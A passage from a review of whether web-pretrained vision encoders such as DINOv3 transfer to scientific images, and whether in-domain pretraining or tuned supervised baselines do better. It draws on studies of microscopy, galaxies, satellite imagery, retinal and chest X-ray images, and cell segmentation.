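The scores below are IoU for the mitochondria, first with the frozen encoder and then with LoRA. "Both" means one model trained on the two datasets together, and its score is the average of its scores on the two test sets.

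| Encoder | Lucchi++ | VNC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.717, 0.802 | 0.723, 0.818 | 0.717, 0.826 |
| DINOv3 | 0.717, 0.838 | 0.833, 0.875 | 0.793, 0.847 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.568, 0.624 | 0.573, 0.679 | 0.582, 0.728 |

On a single dataset, a frozen web-image encoder performs fairly well, and LoRA raises its score by 0.04 to 0.12. Networks trained from scratch for the task still tend to do better on Lucchi++.

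In the version of the paper that Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann presented at a workshop in 2026, joint training (the last column) lowered scores to about 0.05 for all three encoders, and LoRA barely helped. The two datasets formed separate clusters in the embedding space, and a linear classifier could tell from an embedding which dataset an image came from with 100% accuracy. LoRA nearly halved a standard measure of the distance between the clusters, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at 100%. Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann concluded that the encoders failed because of a mismatch between two kinds of electron microscope image.

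The cause was in fact an error in the code for joint training. With the error fixed, joint training works about as well as separate training. Frozen DINOv3 scores 0.793 when trained on both datasets, while the two separately trained models average 0.775. With LoRA, joint training scores 0.847 and separate training averages 0.857. OpenCLIP with LoRA clearly benefits from the extra data. The clusters remain, and the linear classifier still tells the datasets apart perfectly, but one decoder can serve both.

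So separate clusters in an embedding space are poor evidence that an encoder will fail, though work on scientific images often argues this way. The joint model trained on images from both laboratories before the test, so the corrected result is weak evidence of how it would perform on images from a laboratory it was not trained on. The VNC scores also come from only three images in a single stack.

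### Galaxies

The best result for claim (a) comes from astronomy. *The Platonic Universe*, which tests the idea that large networks converge on one representation, used embeddings from frozen models in eleven families to predict the redshift, stellar mass and specific star formation rate of 45,000 galaxies. Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, and so indicates its distance. Stellar mass is the total mass of a galaxy's stars, and specific star formation rate is how fast the galaxy forms new stars relative to that mass. The images came from the Hyper Suprime-Cam on the ground-based Subaru telescope and from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST).

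These telescopes record more than three wavelength bands, so the team chose three and treated them as red, green and blue. Brightness also varies far more than in a photograph. To keep faint outskirts visible beside bright centres, the team rescaled each pixel value $x$ as

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\operatorname{arcsinh}\left(\alpha\,\dfrac{x-p_1}{p_{99}-p_1}\right)}{\operatorname{arcsinh}(\alpha)}$$

with $\alpha = 20$ and with $p_1$ and $p_{99}$ set at the 1st and 99th percentiles of brightness. The team computed the percentiles once for each survey and not separately for each image, so a bright galaxy still looks brighter than a faint one after the conversion.

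The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation among galaxies that a linear probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. These are the results on JWST images for the largest or second-largest models in five families:

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Redshift | Stellar mass | Specific star formation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstroPTv2, 850 million parameters | Galaxies | 0.531 | 0.802 | 0.360 |
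| V-JEPA 2, 1 billion | Video and ImageNet | 0.565 | 0.810 | 0.457 |
| I-JEPA, 1 billion | ImageNet | 0.555 | 0.790 | 0.416 |
| DINOv3, 6.7 billion | Web photographs | 0.528 | 0.704 | 0.421 |
| Masked autoencoder, 632 million | ImageNet | 0.357 | 0.668 | 0.310 |

AstroPTv2 is the only one of these models that trained mainly on galaxy images, and it does not stand out. V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden parts of videos, beats it on all three properties on the JWST images and matches it on the ground-based ones. Larger models generally recovered more, with a rank correlation between size and average $R^2$ of 0.51 on the JWST images and 0.59 on the ground-based ones.

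The team reads this as support for Sutton's bitter lesson and advises astronomers to start from general-purpose models. The result holds, but the task suits such models. The reference values for the three properties are estimates, made by fitting theoretical galaxies to each galaxy's measured brightness in many filters. They therefore depend heavily on colour and brightness, which an encoder for photographs should preserve. The team also selected galaxies with a strong signal in both telescopes. Even so, the best model for redshift leaves over 40% of the variation unexplained.

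The results favour the narrower version of convergence that Gröger and colleagues proposed. Models that predicted the physical properties better also agreed more closely about which galaxies are neighbours, but their agreement about overall geometry showed no such trend. The pattern held even when the team compared image embeddings with those of a model trained only on galaxy spectra, which list brightness by wavelength and share almost no surface statistics with pictures. DINOv3 was an exception, as its larger networks moved closer to their 6.7-billion-parameter teacher and further from other groups' models. The team therefore left DINOv3 out of the later tests, which makes the trend look cleaner than it is. Agreement about neighbours rose with size in 74% of comparisons without DINOv3 and in 62% with it.

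Images from radio telescopes are harder for these models. Lastufka, Bait and colleagues (2025), in *Examining vision foundation models for classification and detection*, applied six pretrained vision transformers and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to both optical and radio images. They measured classification by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). On 10,000 optical galaxies in four shape classes, a linear classifier on a frozen encoder scored up to 15% higher than networks trained from scratch. Only the masked autoencoder did worse than such a network, and only when all the labels were available.

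No frozen encoder with a linear classifier reached an F1 of 0.6 when sorting radio galaxies into six classes. Only SigLIP, which learned from captions, and AM-RADIO, which learned to imitate several other foundation models, consistently beat training from scratch. The pretrained models did better at locating sources in radio images, where they matched or beat conventional training.

Lastufka and colleagues then investigated the poor performance. The classes depend on how many separate radio components and how many bright peaks a source has. When the team relabelled the images by peaks alone, scores rose to as much as 0.74, but with labels for components alone, scores reached only 0.63. Astronomers usually count components by finding connected regions above a brightness threshold, but converting the images to ordinary files had discarded the relative brightness this requires. The sources were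 also small. In one typical image, the galaxy filled about one patch, and the encoder's attention, the weighting that determines which patches influence the output, fell mostly on noise.

Cropping tightly around each galaxy raised AM-RADIO's F1 from 0.59 to 0.71, while LoRA alone raised it to 0.69 and full fine-tuning alone to 0.72. Cropping and fine-tuning together gave 0.82. The crops used the known position of each galaxy, which a working system would have to find. Fine-tuning helped the old ResNet-50 even more, raising its F1 from 0.51 to 0.74, slightly above the 0.72 for fine-tuned AM-RADIO.

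### What separates the successes from the failures?

Liu and colleagues explain their results by how closely a scientific image resembles a photograph. Photographs from Instagram mostly show objects, so DINOv3 is good at recognizing shapes. Many diseases visible on an X-ray or CT scan change the shape of something large, whereas reading tissue slides depends on fine texture and PET shows metabolism. This explanation is plausible for medicine, but resemblance can't fully explain the results, because the encoders also worked on galaxies and on mitochondria under an electron microscope, which look little like the contents of Instagram.

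The size of the target probably matters more. In the fly-brain images that Liu and colleagues used for neuron tracing, a DINOv3 patch is 64 nanometres across, while the membrane between two neurons is only around ten nanometres thick. The patch embedding has to record where inside the patch a thin line runs, and one gap in that line can merge two neurons. A mitochondrion is a few hundred nanometres across, so it fills several patches, and a small error at its edge matters little. This would explain why images from the same kind of microscope gave one failure and one success. The radio galaxy results are direct evidence, because cropping changed the apparent size of the target but not the encoder, and the score rose by more than 0.1.

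Some encoders failed because the conversion to a three-channel picture had already removed the information they needed. This happened with the radio images and may have happened with tumour outlining from CT alone, since the tracer uptake that marks a tumour is visible only in PET. The galaxy study avoided the problem by scaling every image in the survey the same way.

Performance also depends on how fine a distinction the task requires. On one set of surgical images, ViT-L reached an IoU of 0.922 when separating tools from background, but only 0.640 when distinguishing the tools from one another. Both tasks used the same images, so the gap can't be due to how much the images differ from web photographs.

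The results also depend on the strength of the baseline and on how much adaptation the test allows. DINOv3 did well against modest baselines, such as CT-CLIP with its 50,000 training scans, and badly on tissue against UNI, which had trained on more than 100 million tiles. Some of the medical successes might disappear against a baseline as strong as UNI. Claim (a) concerns encoders used without adaptation, so by that standard the radio result is a failure, but a scientist who can do some fine-tuning would count it as a partial success. Liu and colleagues tested only frozen encoders, so fine-tuning may also partly fix the failures they found on tissue, PET and neurons.

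No single kind of web pretraining is best on every task. Caption-trained SigLIP was among the best models on galaxies, but OpenCLIP, also trained on captions, was clearly the worst on mitochondria. The only consistent pattern across the two astronomy studies is that masked autoencoders do poorly when frozen, as expected from the earlier warnings about evaluation protocols.

### Had the encoders already seen scientific images?

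The web contains X-rays, micrographs and many pictures of galaxies. A training set of billions of web images may therefore include scientific images, and some successes credited to an encoder's general visual knowledge could come from the accidental inclusion of these images.

There is good evidence that galaxy images in the training data don't explain how well web-trained models do on galaxies. *The Platonic Universe* checked what each model had trained on. I-JEPA trained only on ImageNet, which has no galaxy category, yet it roughly matched AstroPTv2. ImageNet also dates from 2009, more than a decade before JWST took its first pictures, so I-JEPA cannot have trained on anything from that telescope. *The Platonic Universe* acknowledges that some galaxy images may have been in the training data of CLIP, DINOv3 and the vision-language models, but the evidence from I-JEPA does not depend on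 those models.

DINOv3's 1.7 billion training images may have included some micrographs, but on tissue slides it did no better than a ResNet-50 trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. This also suggests that occasional exposure to micrographs does not help much, at least for tissue.

Chest X-rays are a more doubtful case, because DINOv3 may have seen some in training. People post their own X-rays online, and the NIH-14 images have been public since 2017. DINOv3's training pool came mainly from Instagram, which is more likely to contain personal X-rays than copies of a research dataset. Running an ImageNet-only encoder through the same X-ray tests would give a first indication of whether this exposure matters, since ImageNet is small enough to search for medical images. A firmer answer would require training the same encoder twice, once on the full pool and once with every scientific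 image removed.

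## Does pretraining on a field's own images beat pretraining on web images?

Claim (b) is that rerunning the same recipe on a field's own images gives better encoders than running it on web images. No study changes only the pretraining images, though a few come close.

### Five matched pairs of satellite encoders

Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, paired each of five encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images with a web-image encoder that has the same training objective and architecture. SatDINO is DINO trained on satellite images, and DINOv3-SAT is the satellite model that Siméoni and colleagues released alongside DINOv3. SatMAE and Scale-MAE are masked autoencoders. RemoteCLIP is CLIP further trained on captioned aerial images. SatDINO, SatMAE and Scale-MAE were all trained on the colour version of Functional Map of the World (fMoW),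 while DINOv3-SAT was trained on images from Maxar's satellites.

The benchmark compared 14 frozen encoders, including these, on five collections of colour images with one label per image, such as "forest" or "tennis court". A pixel covers six centimetres of ground in some of these images and 30 metres in others. The team fitted classifiers on 10% of each collection, tested them on the other 90%, and repeated this for six random splits. They normalised the images for each encoder as in its own pretraining, because earlier work had shown that this makes ImageNet models much more competitive.

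The table shows the satellite encoder's accuracy with a linear classifier minus its counterpart's, in percentage points. The two figures in parentheses don't count because RemoteCLIP had already trained on the images used to measure them.

| Pair | PatternNet | RSICD | EuroSAT | UC Merced | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatDINO, DINO | +0.3 | +1.9 | +0.1 | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| Scale-MAE, MAE | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 | −2.2 | +1.9 |
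| RemoteCLIP, CLIP | +0.4 | (+2.5) | +1.5 | (+4.2) | +1.7 |
| SatMAE, MAE | −2.0 | −2.6 | −1.2 | −8.8 | −6.5 |
| DINOv3-SAT, DINOv3 | −1.9 | −13.3 | −1.6 | −22.5 | −12.4 |

Satellite pretraining helped three encoders and hurt two, and the losses were much larger than the gains. The gains look larger with a nearest-neighbour classifier, where Scale-MAE leads MAE by 20.7 points on RSICD. PatternNet left little room for improvement because every web-image encoder in the table already scored above 98%.

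DINOv3-SAT did so poorly that Agrawal and colleagues checked whether their method was the cause. Replacing the model's whole-image embedding with the average of its patch embeddings raised its accuracy on UC Merced from 72.7% to 84.9%, so the choice of embedding explained part of its gap with the web model. The web model scored 95.2% with either embedding.

*DINO Soars* (Faulkenberry and Prasad, 2026) also found that the web-trained DINOv3 beat its satellite-trained counterpart, DINOv3-SAT, on five of the six segmentation tasks in GEO-Bench, a standard set of satellite tests. *Rethinking Electro-Optical Vision Foundation Models for Remote Sensing Retrieval* (Park, Seo and Choi, 2026) used each encoder to search a collection for images of the same class. On the colour images of fMoW, DINOv3 reached an F1 of 78.6 and DINOv3-SAT 50.3, though the two were about level on another collection. The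 paper is short and describes DINOv3 as pretrained on ImageNet, which is not how Meta trained it, so the exact set-up is uncertain.

The losses were mostly on small man-made objects. On RESISC45, DINOv3-SAT lost 34.7 points on basketball courts, 34.4 on palaces and 33.0 on tennis courts, but gained 5.9 on mountains. The encoders that benefited from satellite pretraining gained on the same kinds of object. RemoteCLIP, for example, gained 13.0 points on tennis courts. Natural scenes such as deserts and lakes changed little in any pair. DINOv3-SAT's losses may be due to scale. Each pixel in its training images covers about 0.6 metres, so tennis courts always appear at roughly the same size, whereas they appear at many sizes in the test images. Agrawal and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it.

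### Same images, opposite results

The most informative comparison in the study is between SatMAE and Scale-MAE, both ViT-L masked autoencoders pretrained on the same fMoW images. Scale-MAE beat the autoencoder pretrained on ImageNet on four of the five datasets, while SatMAE lost to it on all five. The images cannot explain that difference, so it must come from something in the recipe.

The most visible difference is how Scale-MAE encodes position. A transformer has no built-in sense of where a patch lies in the image, so designers add a code for the patch's row and column. The usual code consists of sines and cosines of the form

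$$\sin\left(\frac{p}{10000^{2i/D}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the row or column number, $D$ is the length of the code and $i$ picks out one entry in it. The third patch from the left gets the same code whether it covers five metres of ground or eight kilometres. Scale-MAE stretches the position by the size of a pixel on the ground:

$$\sin\left(\frac{g}{G}\cdot\frac{p}{10000^{2i/D}}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the ground distance that one pixel covers and $G$ is a reference distance of one metre. The difference between two patches' codes now depends on how many metres apart they are, at any resolution. Unlike the usual decoder, Scale-MAE's rebuilds two versions of the image at different scales, one with the coarse structure and one with the fine detail.

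The benchmark did not use the position code as intended. The datasets lack reliable pixel sizes for individual images, so Agrawal and colleagues set $g$ to one metre for all of them, which reduces the second formula to the first. Scale-MAE therefore won without any information about scale at test time. Its advantage must come from what the encoder learned during training, but the study cannot show whether the position code, the decoder or something else was responsible. Scale-MAE might have done better with correct pixel sizes.

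The matched pairs can also differ in the number of training images and the length of training. RemoteCLIP started from the weights of the CLIP model it is compared with, so its result is evidence about continuing a web encoder's training and only weak evidence about training from scratch. Each model comes from a single training run, and nobody can check what satellite pictures the web collections contain. All the tests used frozen encoders, whole-image labels and only three colour channels, so they left out the extra spectral bands where satellite pretraining might help most.

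### Chest X-rays

*From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) controlled pretraining more closely, but at a much smaller scale. It pretrained a small transformer (ViT-S) several times, each time on a different kind of image, using 100,000 unlabelled images, the same masked-image method and 1,000 passes over the data. Every network then continued training on 75,312 labelled chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The table gives the AUC on further NIH X-rays and on X-rays from Hanoi, which were not used in training.

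| Pretraining images | NIH | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays from another US collection | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Eye scans | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Chest CT | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The ImageNet row is less comparable than the others because it uses ready-made weights. Even so, only chest X-rays beat it. Pretraining on CT, which also uses X-rays and shows the same organs, did slightly worse than pretraining on eye scans. When Krones started from the ImageNet weights and continued pretraining on CT, the NIH score fell from 0.78 to 0.76, which suggests that the network forgot some of what it had learned from photographs. CT's lack of variety may also matter. Krones counted each slice of a scan as an image, and neighbouring slices look almost the same, so 100,000 slices probably contain much less variety than 100,000 X-rays.

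The benefit of pretraining on X-rays depended on the comparison model. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched the X-ray-pretrained transformer on the NIH images, at 0.80, but scored lower than the transformer on the Hanoi images, at 0.85. In this comparison, pretraining on X-rays mainly improved performance at an unfamiliar hospital.

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) also supports pretraining on a field's own images. It studies chest X-ray models trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that the model reveals little about any one patient. Relative to supervised pretraining on ImageNet, switching to chest X-rays mattered more than switching to DINOv3's self-supervised training. However, the X-ray encoder learned from labels because no public self-supervised one existed for that architecture,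 so the study did not test self-supervision on X-rays.

### Retinas

*When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues, 2025) compares RETFound, an encoder with 303 million parameters pretrained on retinal images, with ImageNet-pretrained networks a tenth of its size. All the models were fully fine-tuned. One task used optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section, and three used colour photographs of the back of the eye. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

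| Task | Images | Best small ImageNet network | Best RETFound version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classes, OCT | 24,000 | 97.96 | 97.29 |
| Swelling of the central retina | 2,264 | 99.24 | 99.06 |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 93.19 | 92.57 |
| Diabetic retinopathy, five grades | 143,669 | 69.61 | 71.15 |

RETFound performed best only at grading diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes does to the retina's blood vessels. The five grades differ in small details, and some are rare. Isztl and colleagues conclude that specialised pretraining is justified only for tasks of this kind.

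These numbers deserve some caution because the gap in the second row is at most four images, and the scores are each network's best validation accuracy during training, which inflates them all. By F1, the order reverses on two tasks. The small network is marginally ahead on retinopathy (0.702 against 0.700), while RETFound leads on glaucoma (0.867 against 0.848). The safest reading is that the two perform about equally, which is still a poor result for a model eleven times larger.

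The study also does not isolate the effect of the pretraining images, because the small networks have different architectures from RETFound. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior to a Retina-Specific Model for Detecting Ocular and Systemic Diseases?* (2025) compares models closer in size, fine-tuning RETFound and the 303-million-parameter version of DINOv2 by RETFound's procedure. DINOv2 was better at detecting eye disease and needed fewer labels. RETFound was generally better at predicting disease elsewhere in the body from eye images. Perhaps any good encoder can easily detect spots and bleeding on the retina, while the signs of other diseases are subtler and require extensive pretraining on retinal images.

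RETFound's pretraining method probably accounts for part of its mixed record. The original RETFound is a masked autoencoder, unlike DINOv2. *Representation Transfer of Foundation Models for Ultra-Widefield Retinal Imaging* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared ViT-B encoders that were all pretrained on ImageNet but with different methods, using images that cover about 80% of the retina. When frozen, the masked autoencoder did worse than both the supervised encoder and the self-distilled one, but partly fine-tuning the encoders closed much of the gap. In the comparison by Isztl and colleagues, the version of RETFound that did best on retinopathy had been retrained with DINOv2's method, while the autoencoder version did not reach the top five.

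Pulvirenti, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *When Specialization Helps (and Hurts)*, found the same split on a new kind of image, the retinal angiogram, which doctors take after injecting a dye that makes the blood vessels visible. Public collections of angiograms are small, so the team tested whether pretraining on ordinary retinal photographs could help by fine-tuning six encoders on three angiography tasks. Retinal pretraining consistently improved results when it used DINOv2's method or trained the encoder to predict compressed codes for hidden patches. Retinal masked autoencoders transferred poorly, and their attention patterns varied little from image to image.

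This result is more encouraging than Krones's for pretraining on a related kind of image. An angiogram and a retinal photograph show the same vessels from the same angle, whereas a CT slice and a chest X-ray show the chest from different directions. A shared image layout may matter more than a shared organ, although two studies are too few to be sure.

### Galaxies and very small datasets

All the in-domain encoders so far needed at least 100,000 images. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) pretrained on 11,000 galaxy images from Galaxy10, a dataset that sorts galaxies into ten classes by shape.

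Like self-distillation, LeJEPA trains a network to give matching embeddings to different views of an image. To prevent collapse, it replaces the teacher network with a penalty that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. Because the shape of a cloud is hard to check in hundreds of dimensions, the method projects the embeddings onto many random lines and tests whether the values along each line follow a bell curve. If every image had the same embedding, the values on each line would pile up at one point and the penalty would be large. A single setting controls the balance between matching and the penalty, which matters for small fields because they seldom have the resources to retune a complicated recipe.

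Balestriero and LeCun pretrained several small networks on the galaxies with default settings and compared them with the smallest DINOv2 and DINOv3 transformers. These are the accuracies in per cent on Galaxy10, using all the training labels:

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Frozen, linear classifier | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | Galaxy10 | 78.2 | 83.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Nano | Galaxy10 | 76.5 | 82.7 |
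| LeViT-128 | Galaxy10 | 69.0 | 79.4 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S | Web | 71.4 | 81.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | Web | 67.6 | 78.3 |

A ResNet-34 with 21 million parameters, pretrained with LeJEPA on only 11,000 galaxies, beat a DINOv3 model of about the same size whose teacher had learned from 1.7 billion photographs. This is strong evidence that in-domain pretraining doesn't need a huge dataset. It is weaker evidence that the galaxy images gave the advantage, because the models also differ in architecture and training method. LeViT-128 learned from the same galaxies but lost to DINOv3, which shows how much architecture matters. Pretraining the same ResNet-34 with LeJEPA on photographs would have separated the effect of the images from the effects of architecture and training method.

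On Galaxy10, an I-JEPA model with 630 million parameters scored 62.9%, about 14 points behind LeJEPA's best network. This seems to conflict with *The Platonic Universe*, in which I-JEPA, pretrained on ImageNet alone, did about as well as a large galaxy model. But the tasks differ, since an encoder can estimate a galaxy's mass and distance largely from colour and brightness, while Galaxy10 requires it to distinguish shapes that rarely appear in photographs. The galaxy model in *The Platonic Universe* was also only one attempt at in-domain training, and a different recipe might have produced a better one.

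A cheaper option is to start from a web encoder and continue its pretraining briefly on the new images. Continuing DINOv3's own training is hard because Meta released only the encoder, without the teacher's weights. Rodas, Montesino and colleagues (2025), in *DIET-CP*, avoid the problem by treating every image as its own class. The network sees a randomly cropped and recoloured copy of image $n$ and must answer "$n$". For an embedding $f(x_n)$, the loss is

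$$-\log\frac{\exp(w_n\cdot f(x_n))}{\sum_m \exp(w_m\cdot f(x_n))}$$

where $w_m$ is a learned vector for image $m$. To lower it, the encoder must notice what distinguishes one image from another and ignore the random changes. The method needs no labels and adjusts only the last two layers of the transformer. Training on 1,000 images takes less than ten minutes on one GPU.

On Galaxy10, this raised DINOv3's F1 from 42.45 to 52.09 with a nearest-neighbour classifier and from 57.43 to 62.98 with a linear one. DINOv2 gained more with nearest neighbours, rising from 30.53 to 58.30 and overtaking DINOv3. Averaged over nine small medical datasets, DINOv3 gained 12.4 points with nearest neighbours and 4.4 with a linear classifier, but the linear score for grading diabetic retinopathy fell by 4.3 points. Because each encoder serves as its own baseline, this design controls for architecture and original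 training better than any other comparison here. The linear-classifier gains are more trustworthy, because much of the nearest-neighbour gain probably comes from rearranging information the encoder already had.

### When does in-domain pretraining pay?

Pretraining on a field's own images helps mainly where web-pretrained encoders are weak. LeJEPA's small networks beat I-JEPA on galaxies, but on photographs of flowers, food and everyday objects, I-JEPA beat the networks pretrained on those same datasets. Brief training with DIET-CP on 1,000 photographs lowered DINOv3's linear score by 12.4 points on aircraft and 8.6 on food, because it damaged an encoder that already handled photographs well. Further pretraining will therefore probably help little, and may do harm, when a scientist's images resemble photographs.

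The pretraining images also need to resemble the ones the encoder will be used on. Park and colleagues tested satellite encoders on the collection used for pretraining and on other collections. On fMoW's colour images, Scale-MAE scored an F1 of 64.3 after pretraining on fMoW and 48.2 after pretraining on other satellite collections, while the ImageNet autoencoder scored 58.7. Agrawal and colleagues found a smaller penalty, since Scale-MAE beat the ImageNet autoencoder on most datasets that Scale-MAE had not been trained on. Both results suggest that satellite images are too varied to count as one domain.

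How much a field gains depends on which web encoder it would otherwise use. SatDINO beat DINO in every comparison, but DINO was trained only on ImageNet. Against the DINOv3 model of the same size, SatDINO's linear score is higher on three datasets and lower on two, never by more than one point. SatDINO learned from a far smaller collection than DINOv3 did, so this result is impressive support for claim (b). It matters less to users, because DINOv3 is free to download and its larger ViT-L version had the best average rank of all 14 encoders. This comparison doesn't show whether SatDINO would pull ahead if scaled up to far more satellite images.

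In-domain pretraining matters most when labels are scarce. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the classifier on 1% of the labels, Scale-MAE led its counterpart by 15.4 points on RSICD. With 50% of the labels, it led by 2.5 points. A poor choice of encoder also matters less with more labels, as DINOv3-SAT's deficit on UC Merced shrank from 46.1 points to 8.0. Fine-tuning narrows the differences too. On Galaxy10, the lead of LeJEPA's best network over DINOv3 fell from 6.8 points to 1.7 after full fine-tuning. A laboratory with many labels and the computing power to fine-tune therefore has much less to gain from a specialised encoder.

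Since a label such as "pretrained on satellite images" predicts so little, Agrawal and colleagues advise users to compare candidate encoders on a small labelled sample of their own data. They suggest a quick measure, the silhouette score, that needs no trained classifier. For each image it compares the average distance $a$ to images of its own class with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other class:

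$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An encoder that separates the classes well has an average close to 1. On four of the five datasets, ranking the 14 encoders by this score gave nearly the same order as ranking them by nearest-neighbour accuracy, with correlations of at least 0.96, even when the team computed the score from only the 10% of images used for training. This agreement is expected because both measures depend on which images lie close together. On EuroSAT, which has only ten broad land-cover classes, the correlation was 0.68.

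## Do pretrained models beat small models trained from scratch?

Language researchers mostly stopped training networks from scratch after BERT appeared in 2018, because fine-tuned BERT models far outperformed networks trained only on the target task.

Xu and colleagues ask whether satellite imaging, cell segmentation and medical segmentation have had a "BERT moment", when BERT-scale models come to dominate supervised ones. They call a model BERT-scale if it has at least 100 million parameters and trained on at least 100 times as much data as the field's supervised tasks provide. By this standard, none of the three fields has had its moment, although in medicine pretraining gives a clear advantage on images from unfamiliar hospitals.

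A field can stop comparing pretrained models with small models trained from scratch before the pretrained models start to win. Xu and colleagues found that many papers compare a new foundation model only with other foundation models, a practice they call an "echo chamber".

### How DASHA builds a baseline

A fair test needs a good supervised network for every task, and designing networks for fifty tasks by hand would take too long. Xu and colleagues automated the design with a pipeline called DASHA, which uses only the target task's data.

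1. DASHA starts from a standard convolutional network. For satellite images this is a wide ResNet, a variant of ResNet with fewer layers and more channels in each.
2. It chooses a kernel size and a dilation rate for every convolutional layer. The kernel is the small grid of weights that the layer slides over the image, and the dilation rate sets how far apart the pixels it reads are. A kernel of width $k$ with dilation $d$ spans $d(k-1)+1$ pixels, so a 3-by-3 kernel covers 3 pixels at dilation 1 and 9 pixels at dilation 4, with the same nine weights. The candidates share weights during the search, so the search takes less time than training the network once.
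3. It tunes the training settings. The program tries 200 combinations of learning rate, weight decay, momentum, dropout and random seed, trains each for at most 20 passes over the data, and repeatedly drops the weaker half.
4. It trains the winner for 200 passes and keeps the version that scores best on validation images.

A human expert might design something better, so Xu and colleagues treat DASHA's scores as a lower bound on what supervised learning can do.

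### Satellite images

The satellite test covers nine classification tasks, such as spotting brick kilns, naming crops and identifying causes of deforestation, on images with 3 to 18 channels. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned every pretrained model themselves. The table gives the average score in per cent (accuracy, or mAP where an image can have several labels) and the average rank among the 15 models, where lower is better.

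| Model | Parameters (millions) | Pretraining images | Average score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOFA-Large | 337 | 8 million | 78.80 | 3.50 |
| DOFA-Base | 111 | 8 million | 78.44 | 4.50 |
| CROMA-Large | 312 | 2 million | 78.03 | 5.44 |
| DASHA | 32 | none | 77.85 | 6.06 |
| SatMAE-Large | 303 | 700,000 | 77.75 | 7.56 |
| Satlas | 90 | 45 million | 77.47 | 6.33 |
| CROMA-Base | 91 | 2 million | 77.39 | 7.22 |
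| Clay | 92 | 70 million | 77.33 | 7.50 |
| GFM | 87 | 1.3 million | 77.18 | 9.00 |
| Scale-MAE | 323 | 363,600 | 77.10 | 8.21 |
| SatMAE-Base | 86 | 700,000 | 76.99 | 9.89 |
| Swin-Base (ImageNet) | 87 | 14 million | 76.69 | 8.72 |
| U-Net | 17 | none | 75.73 | 9.94 |
| Wide ResNet | 17 | none | 73.97 | 12.89 |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | none | 73.76 | 13.22 |

DASHA came fourth, less than a point behind a model ten times its size. It did not beat the best satellite models, so these results support only the "match" part of the paper's headline claim that supervised models "match or even outperform" foundation models. Ordinary convolutional networks did worse than nearly all the pretrained models, so the search for kernel sizes and dilation rates mattered a great deal. On fMoW-Sentinel, which has 62 classes, DASHA raised the wide ResNet's accuracy from 49.0% to 57.2%.

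The average understates the differences between the models. On three of the nine tasks, every model with published task-by-task scores got at least 96% right, which leaves almost no room for differences. On most of the other six, DASHA trailed the best pretrained model by one to four points.

The set-up favoured each side in different ways. Xu and colleagues tuned DASHA on validation images but followed earlier practice for the foundation models, which uses no validation set and gave those models an easier test. However, their fine-tuned versions of the foundation models consistently scored below the developers' published results. CROMA also accepts only 12 channels, so it received blank ones on some tasks. Without the two tasks where this matters most, CROMA-Large scored 79.06 and DASHA 78.00.

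DASHA used much less compute than DOFA-Large. Its search, tuning and training took 38 GPU-hours, while tuning and fine-tuning DOFA-Large took an estimated 94, not counting pretraining.

In genomics, DASHA beat every foundation model on a standard benchmark. In time-series forecasting, a tuned version of a century-old linear method was competitive with most models.

### Cells under a microscope

*UCell* compared a small model with much larger ones at outlining individual cells. The main comparison was with Cellpose-SAM, which has 308 million parameters and builds on Segment Anything (SAM), a general model trained on a billion outlines in photographs. SAMCell, with 91 million parameters, also builds on SAM. Cellpose, an older model that many laboratories use, has 13 million parameters.

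The larger version of UCell has about 26 million parameters and uses them repeatedly. One layer turns the image into a grid of embeddings $x$. A transformer of only two layers then processes the grid 21 times, each time receiving its own previous output together with the original embeddings:

$$z^{i} = f\!\left(z^{i-1};\,x\right)$$

The network gains depth without adding weights. A last layer converts the final $z$ into a map of arrows, from which a program reconstructs each cell's outline. Training through all 21 rounds at once would need too much memory, so the team split them into three blocks, compared each block's output with the correct outlines, and propagated the error back only within that block. When the team stopped UCell at earlier rounds, they found that the outlines kept improving over most of the rounds.

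The table gives Dice scores averaged over cells, with larger cells weighted more heavily. UCell was trained on the first four datasets, using different images from those in the test.

| Dataset | UCell, 26 million | Cellpose-SAM, 308 million | SAMCell, 91 million | Cellpose, 13 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cellpose | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.848 | 0.801 |
| LIVECell | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.801 | 0.621 |
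| TissueNet | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.644 | 0.642 |
| NIPS challenge | 0.867 | 0.772 | 0.492 | 0.388 |
| Plant ovules (new) | 0.830 | 0.826 | 0.769 | 0.734 |
| PBL-HEK cells (new) | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.461 |
| PBL-N2A cells (new) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.857 | 0.787 |
| MUSC cells (new) | 0.366 | 0.436 | 0.384 | 0.267 |

UCell roughly matched a model twelve times its size. Its large win over Cellpose-SAM on the NIPS data means little, because Cellpose-SAM's training data excluded part of that dataset. The new datasets give a noisier comparison, and each PBL set has only five images. Every model failed on the MUSC images.

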